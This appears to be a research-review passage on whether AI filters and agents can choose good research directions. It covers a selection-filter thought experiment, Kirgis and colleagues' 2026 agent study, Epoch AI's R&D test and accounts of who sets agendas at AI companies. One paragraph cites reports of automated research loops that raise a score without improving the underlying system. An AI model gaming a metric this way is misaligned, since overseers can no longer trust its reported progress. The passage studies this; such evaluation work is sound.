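A selection filter trained on reviews, citations or journal decisions learns which kinds of work people approved of in the past. Even if its predictions are accurate, it might therefore reject an unusual direction that would later prove important. No one seems to have tested this directly.

Suppose a group has 950 conventional directions and 50 unusual ones. A fifth of the conventional directions succeed, and each success is worth 1. Only two of the unusual directions succeed, but each is worth 100. The conventional directions are worth 190 in total and the unusual ones 200. A filter trained to predict success would correctly rate every unusual direction lower than the conventional ones. If the group followed the filter, it would lose more than half of the total value.

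Training on pairs, the method used for Scientific Judge, creates the same problem. An unusual direction loses most comparisons with conventional ones, and a win by 10,000 citations counts the same as a win by ten. A filter that predicted the size of the impact could do better in principle, but it would have very few big successes to learn from.

Feedback from experiments can also narrow what models try. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes automated research loops that keep returning to a shrinking set of changes because those changes reliably raise the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

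However, most unusual ideas are probably bad, and the reviewers in *IdeaTaste* expected the unmatched proposals to fail more often, so rejecting them would usually be right. If agents seldom propose new questions, the filter may have few good ones to reject. A group could protect itself against rejecting good ideas by spending part of its budget on directions that the filter rates as uncertain, much as DeepScientist's method favours uncertain options. It would also learn what happens to ideas that the filter would normally discard.

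Researchers could test a filter on past cases by training it only on papers from before some date, then showing it directions that were unpopular at the time but later became important. They would also need to include unusual directions from the same period that never became important, because otherwise a filter that approved every unusual direction would get a perfect score.

### Changing direction when an idea fails

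Someone doing open-ended research has to keep choosing directions as the results come in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

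The agents' papers were both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled almost all the engineering, and their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But they gave up on their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The second ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was trying to build could not work, although it had about 110 hours left.

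This experiment also bears on whether skill at reviewing transfers to choosing research directions. Each agent could send its drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The writing agent usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing its claims, and didn't use the criticism to find a better direction.

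However, the reviewer may not have been very discerning. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The actual reviewer also mostly rated the papers as weak rejections, while the experts thought they were nowhere near acceptable. The agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results instead of starting again.

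Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same problems. Still, two questions are a small sample. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Opus 4.8 is also older than the Claude models that did best in *TasteVal*. Some of the core researchers are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

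Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave agents a more measurable goal in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of processor time on experiments.

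This is a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose a method already known to work. Many researchers were probably trying to improve training at the same time, and most didn't invent anything as good. The low score also doesn't show whether the agents chose poor ideas or failed to make good ones work.

### Who sets the agenda at AI companies

AI can speed up a company's research even if people choose all the problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic in November 2026. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This estimate doesn't show whether people or AI chose what to study.

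The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, states that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic's account seems to differ. According to the news site The Decoder, the company said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions". Both accounts could be true if agents make many small choices within projects, such as which setting to try next, while people decide which projects to start. A simple count treats a decision that commits an hour of computing the same as one that commits a team for a year.
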